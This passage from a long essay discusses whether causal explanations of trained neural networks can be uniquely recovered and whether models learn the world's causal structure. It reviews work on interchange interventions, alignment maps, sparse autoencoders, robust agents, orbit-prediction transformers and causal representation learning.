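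Partial knowledge is least adequate for questions about individuals, where even the correct graph and unlimited data may support only a probability.

For a trained network, the causal order is known and experiments are easy to run, so usually only the search is incomplete. A quasi-minimal circuit contains neurons that are sufficient for a behaviour, and it fails without a particular one of them. The whole network may still produce the behaviour without that neuron if other neurons can do the same job.

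## Can the causal structure inside a trained network be recovered?

Anyone who has a network's weights has its full causal graph, with an arrow wherever one neuron feeds into another, and can intervene on any part of it. But the graph of a large network has billions of arrows, and people want an explanation they can follow, such as "it finds the two names in the sentence, detects which one is repeated, and outputs the other". Several short explanations may fit the same network equally well. If they do, it is unclear whether any of them describes how the network works.

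### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers usually judge a short account of a network by the standard of *causal abstraction*. A simple high-level causal model is an abstraction of a network if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and someone proposes that it first works out a + b and then adds c. We can write the proposal as a causal model with one intermediate variable, S:

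- S ← a + b
- output ← S + c

On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. An *interchange intervention* runs the algorithm on the base but gives S its value from the source, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. To test the proposal, a researcher picks the part of the network that supposedly stores S, records its activations on the source, and copies them into the run on the base. The test succeeds if the network also outputs 12. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

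A single success proves little, because an algorithm that added b and c first would also give 12 here, as 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the algorithm that adds a and b first gives 9 + 3 = 12, while the one that adds b and c first gives 1 + 15 = 16.

However, a network would pass every test for both algorithms if its middle layer copied the three inputs and its last layer added all three copies at once. Swapping the copies of a and b together would have exactly the same effect as swapping a + b, and the same is true for b, c and b + c. Both algorithms would therefore have an IIA of 100% on all possible inputs, although no neuron in the middle layer holds either partial sum.

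### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Researchers often begin by finding a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

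One can also start with an algorithm and look for where it might run in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR this way and found 159 distinct ways to match them to the network's neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

An invented circuit shows how one neuron can be several logic gates. One neuron computes h₁ = a + b, another computes h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5), and the output is 3h₁ − 4h₂.

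| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The neurons h₁ and h₂ each take three values. Either one computes OR if we count it as "on" whenever it exceeds its lowest value, and AND if we count it as on only at its highest value. XOR means "OR but not AND", so we can treat h₁ as OR and h₂ as AND, or the other way round, and both interpretations fit every ordinary run.

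An interchange intervention can show whether h₁ represents OR or AND. If we copy h₁ = 1 from a run in which only one input is 1 into the run in which both inputs are 0, the output becomes 3, which counts as a 1 because it is above 0.5. If h₁ is OR, this output is correct, since the swap turned OR on while AND stayed off. If h₁ is AND, the swap should have changed nothing, because AND is off in both runs. Only the interpretation of h₁ as OR fits this result, and it also passes every other test of this kind.

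Interventions can eliminate explanations that observation cannot. The 159 matches are therefore the most informative of Méloux and colleagues' figures, because all of them had already passed interventional tests.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The larger circuit counts are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues examined only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once, although adding gates beyond the fourth made no clear difference.

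Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. This doesn't establish how many explanations a language model has, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models to show why.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement, though. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. By this definition, a network with two working copies of an OR gate has at least two "incompatible" explanations, even though each accurately describes one copy. The explanations conflict only if someone adds to one of them that its gate is the only one.

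### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

In a large network, a variable may not have its own neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. For the network that copies its inputs, a map could replace the copies of a and b with their sum and difference. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. A researcher changes the sum to 9, leaves the difference at −1, and converts back to the original coordinates. The copies of a and b are then 4 and 5, and the network outputs 12.

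A widely used method called distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. It normally considers only linear maps, like the one in this example. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that we can then map any network to any algorithm under five conditions:

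- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

The proof works roughly as follows. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the state of a layer reveals the entire input. A sufficiently complicated map can use that state to look up what the algorithm would output after a given swap, then convert the answer back to some pattern of activations that produces this output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting.

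They also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. In a small network with random weights, IIA with a similar map was over 80% on a task about whether pairs of vectors were equal.

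One algorithm for that equality task copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, no better than chance, even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Still, the results for random models show that perfect IIA is not evidence of a learned mechanism when the map can be this flexible.

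### Directions that the network does not normally use

Even a linear map can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden neurons hold the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first neuron is not connected to the output and the second is always 0, so the third alone produces the output.

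If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher could intervene on the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, replacing the base's position along that direction with the source's and leaving everything else unchanged. The hidden values would become (3, 2, 1), and the output would be 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is a perfect success by IIA, as it would be for any pair of inputs. But the intervention works by activating the second neuron, which stays at zero whenever the network runs normally.

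Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on the same kind of sentence with two names. They replaced activations with those from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A loss of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. They tried this in one layer of neurons that an earlier study had found unimportant for the task, and in the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads and adds to.

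| What they replaced | Preference lost |
|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without a part that has little effect on its own | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Leaving out the part of the direction with no path to the output eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test, as one would expect of a direction the model normally uses.

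Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

The first objection has some force against the toy network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and illusory directions in this network is artificial, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can give the supposedly illusory direction the role of the third neuron. They reply that in a real language model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a layer of neurons and the residual stream. This is a good reply if the boundaries between components matter, and for a realist they do,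 because they are part of the network's actual causal graph.

A critical realist could also describe the misleading direction as a real influence masked by another, since critical realism allows for masked powers. In the toy network, intervening along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, and the matching intervention along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. When the input changes normally, the two effects cancel, which is the same kind of cancellation that makes causal faithfulness fail. But Makelov and colleagues' results suggest that such a pair would exist in almost every layer of neurons between two communicating components, and they consider this implausible. It is also simpler to say that the toy network doesn't use the second neuron.

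Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side states its goal. An engineer who only wants to control the output can use the misleading direction, since intervening on it changes the output. But citing that direction to explain an answer the network gave without any intervention would be a mistake.

### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Researchers also disagree about the units in which to describe a network. Some hoped that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few components, would find a unique and complete list of the basic features a model uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

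Inserting features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one showed that the smaller one was incomplete. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, report that it lacked about a third of the larger one's features. An even larger autoencoder might find more.

The features of a large autoencoder are not basic either. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that those features often break down into combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder. A hypothetical feature for French cheese, for example, might combine one for France with one for cheese. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to find another way of identifying basic units or to choose the autoencoder size that suits their task.

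Lin and Liu go further, arguing that if no set of features is privileged, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation and nobody is justified in attributing behaviour to individual features. That doesn't follow. A map of a country's regions and a map of its towns list different things, but neither is arbitrary, and both can be accurate. The requirement that only a few features be active at once also rules out most rotations. Leask and colleagues' results do undermine the idea that a model has one correct list of features.

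### Stronger claims than the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 186 claims about the inside of models, taken from 50 papers. They compared the level of Pearl's ladder that each method can support with the level that the wording suggests. For example, a simple classifier may be able to predict parts of speech from a model's activations. This is an association, but a researcher may write that the model "encodes" parts of speech, which suggests that the model uses the information. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers.

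This figure is approximate. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the original coding with human oversight. The share fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues excluded cases that rested only on conventional verbs or on the word "the", as in "the circuit". When they reran the model through an automated procedure, it found a gap in 41.9% of cases. Seven language models' ratings of how strong the claims were agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues say they are measuring the risk of misreading, not whether the findings are wrong.

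Joshi and colleagues' scale also combines the problem of answering counterfactual questions with the problem of ruling out other explanations. Most of the gaps they found were of one level. Typically, the evidence came from an intervention, but they coded the claim as counterfactual because it implied that a mechanism was unique or necessary. Researchers can answer ordinary counterfactual questions about a deterministic network by rerunning it, but even knowing every answer wouldn't make an explanation unique, as the network that copies its inputs shows. Joshi and colleagues accept that ruling out alternatives is a separate requirement, and it is the one that claims about "the circuit" usually fail to meet.

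Lin and Liu examined ten papers to see whether researchers stated the assumptions that connect their evidence to their causal claims. For instance, researchers who copy activations from one run to another must assume that this doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. None of the papers had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. In eight, the researchers relied wholly or partly on a measure of how well their explanation fitted, instead of stating why the fit supported a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu argue that a good fit does not by itself establish a causal claim.

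They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds very little, because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed on how fully assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of papers. The smaller audit is better evidence because it covered the main text, but only one person coded it and the sample was not random. A missing section is also a minor fault if the assumptions appear elsewhere in the paper. Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on the audit figures. They want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say what would follow if it were false.

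### Ruling out rival explanations

An obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. So linear maps can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't, at least in this case.

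The restriction to linear maps is hard to justify. There is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. A researcher who assumes linearity to test an algorithm also can't cite the result as evidence that the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues say their results make the linear hypothesis look attractive but admit they can't formally explain why. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can add something the model lacks. A preference for simplicity may also leave several candidates. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by preferring the sparsest circuits, and the two algorithms for adding three numbers both use linear maps and are equally simple.

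Testing on new inputs is a better defence against maps that work like lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its IIA was low when they tested it on sentences with another set. The same kind of map had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, so researchers need to vary whatever the map might have memorised. But new inputs can't separate explanations that agree on every input. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise they added, and many explanations fit all four.

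An accuracy measured on a few thousand interventions is only an estimate, and researchers often watch the results as they come in and stop when they look good. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks researchers to state in advance which inputs and interventions the estimate should cover, then provides bounds on fidelity that remain valid however often they check the results. If the number of tests is fixed beforehand, a simple bound requires about 740 tests to estimate fidelity to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 1 point. In Asiaee's experiments, bounds that adapt to the variation in the results reduced the number of tests needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30. Researchers may also test suspected weaknesses more heavily, as long as they reweight the results so that the estimate still refers to the original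 set of interventions.

A claim about an explanation's fidelity has to specify the interventions used to test it. Suppose an explanation has ten variables and each test swaps every variable with probability p. A test swaps one variable on average when p = 0.1, and five when p = 0.5. The explanation might predict the effects of these swaps well at p = 0.1 but badly at p = 0.5, so "99% fidelity" means little without the value of p.

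Certification makes it much harder to overstate how well an explanation fits, but it doesn't help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well. For example, both algorithms for adding three numbers would be certified.

### What equivalent explanations have in common

If no test can distinguish two explanations, we can treat what they have in common as the real discovery. Joshi and colleagues defend a similar view. They compare different representations of a network to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which assign different numbers to a point but describe the same geometry. Their position is close to *structural realism*, which holds that science gives us knowledge of the relations between things but not of the things themselves. On this view, the two algorithms for adding three numbers are the same in every way that matters. Both imply that the output rises by 1 whenever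 any input rises by 1, whatever the other inputs are.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They try to detect this equivalence without writing either explanation down. To compare two models, they make variants of each by altering components that don't contribute to the task, then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to its parent's than to the other model's. If they aren't, the two models probably work in the same way and get a score near 1.

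They tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored highly. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, scores averaged at least 0.73 within each of the two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, but 0.13 between them. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

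This is good evidence that something about a network's method stays the same when we describe it differently. But to use the procedure, researchers must know which components don't matter, and for the language models Sun and Toneva took this from the earlier circuit studies. If many circuits would work equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the result. A high score also shows only that two models work alike, not how either works.

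Whether shared structure is enough for a realist depends partly on how much the equivalent explanations share. With unrestricted alignment maps, they include every algorithm that gives the right answers. These algorithms may share only their inputs and outputs, which don't explain a network's inner workings. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we know only that some relations among a set of things have a certain structure, Newman argued, we know hardly more than how many things there are. The usual answer is to consider only relations that are real for some independent reason. For a network, these could be the actual connections between its components, which is why it matters that Makelov and colleagues' rotation would have to cut across them.

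It also matters which tests define the class. Joshi and colleagues say that what we can discover about a model depends on the interactions available to us, and that representations which behave identically under all of those are equivalent for our purposes. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Bhaskar could have used the same example against them, because the filing was already magnetised before anyone fetched the magnet. A class defined by the tests available at the time would have left out a real power. A realist should therefore define the class by all possible interventions on the network's actual components, whether or not anyone has carried them out. Researchers can perform any one of these interventions, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

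Joshi and colleagues are willing to remain agnostic about what lies behind the shared structure. They cite Kant's view that we cannot know things in themselves and call it "critical realism", a name Bhaskar used for nearly the opposite view. Someone who follows Woodward and wants only true dependences can accept the shared structure as it stands, while a follower of Bhaskar will also want to know what produces it.

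That demand is easy to meet for a small network. In the one that adds three numbers, we can see that three copies feed directly into the output. Both algorithms correctly describe what happens when someone swaps two of the copies together, but neither is true as a claim that the network computes a partial sum first. The realist doesn't have to choose between them or accept only what they have in common, because the lower-level mechanism explains why both work.

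This is much harder in a language model, where the low-level mechanism is too complicated to read and the interesting claims are about variables such as the order of two names or the honesty of an answer. The best reason to believe such a variable is real is that every explanation that survives demanding tests includes it. In the invented XOR circuit, observation left open whether h₁ computed OR or AND, and one intervention ruled out AND. If some surviving explanations of a language model include a variable for honesty but others predict the model's behaviour equally well without one, researchers have found a way to influence the model but don't yet have grounds for saying it represents honesty.

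## Can the world's causal structure be recovered from a trained model?

Training would have produced the same model, f(S) = S, if savings caused repayment directly. Someone could learn everything about how f turns savings into a score and still not know whether adding money to an account would help its owner repay.

A trained model can reveal more about the world only if it depends on the world's causes in some way that f doesn't. This could happen because the model stays accurate under changes that would make an ordinary predictor fail, or because its training data include experimental results.

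### What an adaptable agent must know

Random top-ups to people's savings would lower the best slope for predicting repayment in the lender's world but leave it at 1 in the world where savings cause repayment. So if a model gave the right slope as soon as someone told it about the top-ups, we could tell from that slope which world it was in.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general result of this kind. They define an agent as anything that chooses a decision to score well on a known objective, which includes classifiers. The agent receives a description of how its environment has changed. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that refers only to that variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant, or *mixtures*, in which chance determines which of several local interventions takes place. The agent's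 *regret* is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, the best decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine a causal model of everything that affects the score. If the agent's regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

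The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a bank gains 1 by approving someone who will repay, loses 1 by approving someone who won't, and gets 0 by refusing. The agent should approve whenever the probability of repayment is above one half. Let q be the unknown probability that people repay when someone has set their savings high. Suppose the agent can't see an applicant's file. We tell it that, with probability p, someone has set the applicant's savings high, and that otherwise someone has made sure the applicant will default. The overall probability of repayment is pq, so the best decision switches from refusal to approval at p = 1/(2q). If the agent switches at p = 0.625, then q must be 0.8.

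We repeat the procedure with savings set low. If the agent switches at 0.625 again, savings make no difference to repayment. If it switches at about 0.83, the probability of repayment with low savings is 0.6, so savings have an effect. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch a little too early or too late, so from a switch at 0.625 we could infer only that q lies between 0.72 and 0.88, and we could miss a small effect of savings. Richens and Everitt ask many questions like these to recover the whole graph, including variables the agent never observes.

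The theorem has exceptions. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of outcomes may never affect the expected score, in which case it can't be inferred from the agent's decisions. The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the score. This holds for most prediction tasks but not for a robot that moves objects, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

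The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, seen or unseen. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and who must judge their risks without experimenting on them first. The lender's f gives one score for each level of savings, whatever has happened to the savings, so it does not adjust for interventions as the doctor must.

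The theorem also implies a limit on training. Records of savings and repayment fit both worlds, so no algorithm can use these records alone to produce a model guaranteed to cope with top-ups in either world. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the problem of adapting to new conditions. Further data can help. For instance, if savings change when someone changes repayment, repayment must affect savings.

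The theorem is harder to use for discovering causes. To check that a model still works when accounts are topped up, the lender would have to top up some accounts, which would show the effect directly. A model that had passed many such tests might be useful for predicting the effects of changes nobody had tried, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that those predictions were correct.

### Agents that pursue many goals

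Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can see the current state in full and get from any state to any other. It receives goals with up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices are then enough to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

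√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of up to 501. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the permitted error at 51 steps is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so an agent can be quite competent while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

The method gives the agent goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and records which one it chooses. For instance, a robot could choose between opening a stiff door on at most k of its next 100 attempts and opening it on more than k. If its choice switches at around k = 70, the door probably opens on about 70% of attempts.

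Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next state may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses as well as possible. They also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

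The recovered model predicts the next state as a whole, which may leave open how the variables within that state affect one another. If savings and repayment change in the same month, the same probabilities may fit savings affecting repayment or repayment affecting savings. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent that could top up accounts itself would have to learn how its top-ups affect repayment, which is a causal fact, but it would not have to know why they have that effect.

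The theorem doesn't cover environments with hidden variables, such as the lender's missing income records. It shows that someone else could construct a world model from the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with one.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that predict sequences well have learned the laws or states behind those sequences. The test is called an *inductive-bias probe*, after inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some conclusions over others when the data allow several.

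In one of their cases, they trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves so far. To probe a network, they labelled every board position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the network on a small sample of labelled games, and looked at its labels for other games. If the network has learned to treat games that reach the same position as equivalent, it should give them the same label, even though there is no right label for a position outside the sample. Repeating this with many random labellings gives one score for treating identical positions alike and another for telling different positions apart. A perfect network would score 1 on both.

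After fine-tuning, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had been trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on moves had improved neither score. With training, the other four types of network treated identical positions more consistently but were worse at telling different ones apart. Yet the trained networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time or more.

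When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They concluded that the networks tend to group positions by which moves are legal.

A transformer trained on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. It did badly when it was fine-tuned to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. After it was fine-tuned on a larger set of solar systems, a search for the formula that best described its predictions produced a different formula for each of five samples. None resembled Newton's law, and in one the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search did find Newton's law when applied to a model that had received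 the true masses, positions and velocities.

These results seem to conflict with an earlier Othello study that Richens and Everitt describe, but both findings could be right. In the earlier study, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, much as in a successful interchange intervention. A network may use information about the board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something new. The probe also tests the fine-tuning method along with the network, so a poor score might mean that fine-tuning failed to use what the network had learned. The scores still have practical value, because networks that scored better were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board.

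### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used the raw coordinates of a planet orbiting a fixed star, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors.

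They then changed how many past positions the network had access to, and measured how much of the variation in different quantities a linear formula could predict from its activations.

| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 99.9% | About 90% |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | About 90% | 99.8% |

The network with the long view seems to do what Johannes Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing along it. The network with the short view works more like Isaac Newton. Writing r for a planet's position, Δt for the time between observations and GM for the strength of the star's gravity, Newton's laws give approximately

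r(next) = 2r(now) − r(before) − (Δt)² GM r(now)/|r(now)|³

The last term comes from the force, so computing something like it would help a network that is given only two positions.

The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. This is evidence against the idea that training for accuracy alone will lead a model to the underlying mechanism. The researchers got a Newtonian model by giving the network less information and accepting larger errors.

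The Keplerian network hadn't learned anything false, since the planets in the data do move in ellipses. But an ellipse describes only a planet's path, not what keeps the planet on it. If a passing object knocked the planet off course, the positions from before the collision would not lie on its new path, but the formula above would apply again as soon as there were two new positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian type of model will work in conditions very different from those in its training data.

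Even the Newtonian network had learned less than Newton's law. Every simulated star had the same mass, and two positions aren't enough to work out a different star's mass, so the network's predictions would be wrong around a heavier star. The force can be read from the activations, but that doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require only two. Locality in time is a very general assumption, as they say, but someone studying an unfamiliar system wouldn't know how long the window should be.

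Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* that a generic network trained with few theoretical constraints doesn't meet the conditions for representing a system scientifically, and that constraints motivated by theory can help it meet them. The short window is one such constraint, so the result is partly due to the theory the researchers started with.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) is more willing to credit generic networks with understanding. On this account, a system understands some property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and supports reliable prediction. The connection resembles the link between model and phenomenon that Sullivan requires. Freeborn thinks deep networks often satisfy these conditions, but in a "fractured"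 way. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the target, and their competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable only locally.

This fits the five incompatible force laws well. But the lender's f also tracks a real regularity, and it does not show what effect savings have. Freeborn accepts that meeting these conditions may not be enough for the understanding that causal explanation provides.

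### Causal facts learned from text

Language models can also get causal knowledge from what people write about causes. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out that one can learn how altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places or by reading an encyclopaedia. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone almost never settle what an intervention would do. But the theorem doesn't prevent a model from learning the answer if somebody has written it down and the text is in its training data.

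Zečević and colleagues define a *meta SCM* (structural causal model) as a causal model whose observational data contain the answers to questions about interventions in another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because both depend on wealth. A reader can't rule out an effect of chocolate from a table of chocolate consumption and laureates, but can from a document that contains the causal graph. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the relevant fact was in the training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. On this view, the models are "causal parrots" that repeat facts about causes without inferring them.

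The paper's test scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from models several generations old and are not evidence about what models can do in 2026. On questions about chains such as "A causes B and B causes C", GPT-3 got 45% right, while a model that always answered yes would have got 75%. GPT-4 got them all right, though Zečević and colleagues suspected that it had seen the questions, which they had already published.

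One of the older results counts against a simple version of the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains involving invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", which no existing text could have described. It could have learned the form of the inference from text, but applying that form to new premises is more than reciting a fact. It is still much less than discovering a cause, because the questions included the premises.

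The conjecture is very hard to test directly. Zečević and colleagues say it may be infeasible to identify which causal facts were in the training data and to show that they were the best answers under the training objective. A more practical test would be whether the model can infer the causal structure of a system that nobody has yet described, either from data or by choosing experiments.

A model can legitimately learn about causes from text, just as most people know that smoking causes cancer only because someone told them. If a language model's training data include a report of a randomised trial of savings top-ups, the model has been trained on evidence that the lender's own records can't provide. But anyone who consults the model then gets the findings of whoever ran the trial, possibly mixed with false statements from other texts, and would need to trace the answer to its source to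 check it.

### Hidden causes

In most of these examples, someone had already chosen the variables. A scientist who trains a network on images or sensor readings may want it to discover the variables too. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover hidden causal variables, and the causal relations between them, from the observations those variables produce.

Suppose another lender records only a customer's account balance, B, and monthly spending, C. These depend on two independent hidden traits, income I and thrift T:

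- B ← I + T
- C ← I − T

Both traits are normally distributed with a variance of 1, so B and C are independent of each other, each with a variance of 2. An analyst could therefore take the two recorded figures to be the basic traits. That would fit the records perfectly, but so would infinitely many other combinations of I and T, and more records would not show which is right.

If the traits weren't normally distributed, the analyst could rule out most of these combinations, because the combinations would no longer be independent of each other. But this works only if the traits combine in a simple way, such as by addition. If they can combine in any smooth, reversible way, one can stretch each trait's scale until it is normally distributed, rotate the pair through some angle, and then undo the stretching. This produces two new independent traits that have the same distributions as the old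 ones but are each a mixture of both. An adjusted formula then turns the new traits into exactly the same records. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that hidden variables can't be recovered from observations alone without some additional structure.

Interventions can supply this structure. Suppose a pay rise increases some customers' income by 1 and leaves their thrift unchanged. Their balances (B) and spending (C) both rise by 1. A savings campaign that increases only thrift, also by 1, raises balances by 1 and lowers spending by 1. If the analyst knows that each event changed just one trait, the two traits must be proportional to B + C and B − C. The analyst can't learn the traits' names or units from the data, so researchers say that such variables are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling.

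If the pay rise and the campaign always happened together, balances would rise by 2 and spending would stay the same. The analyst would then mistake the balance for a basic trait. Joshi and colleagues say that recovering both the hidden variables and the arrows between them typically requires data from several interventions. One method they describe learns from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It can separate concepts that sometimes change independently, but not those that always change together.

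A network trained in the ordinary way on balances and spending could predict equally well with any pair of internal variables. If researchers find that its variables match income and thrift, they need to know what in the training data or the network's design favoured that pair.

### Does a model's success show that it is accurate?

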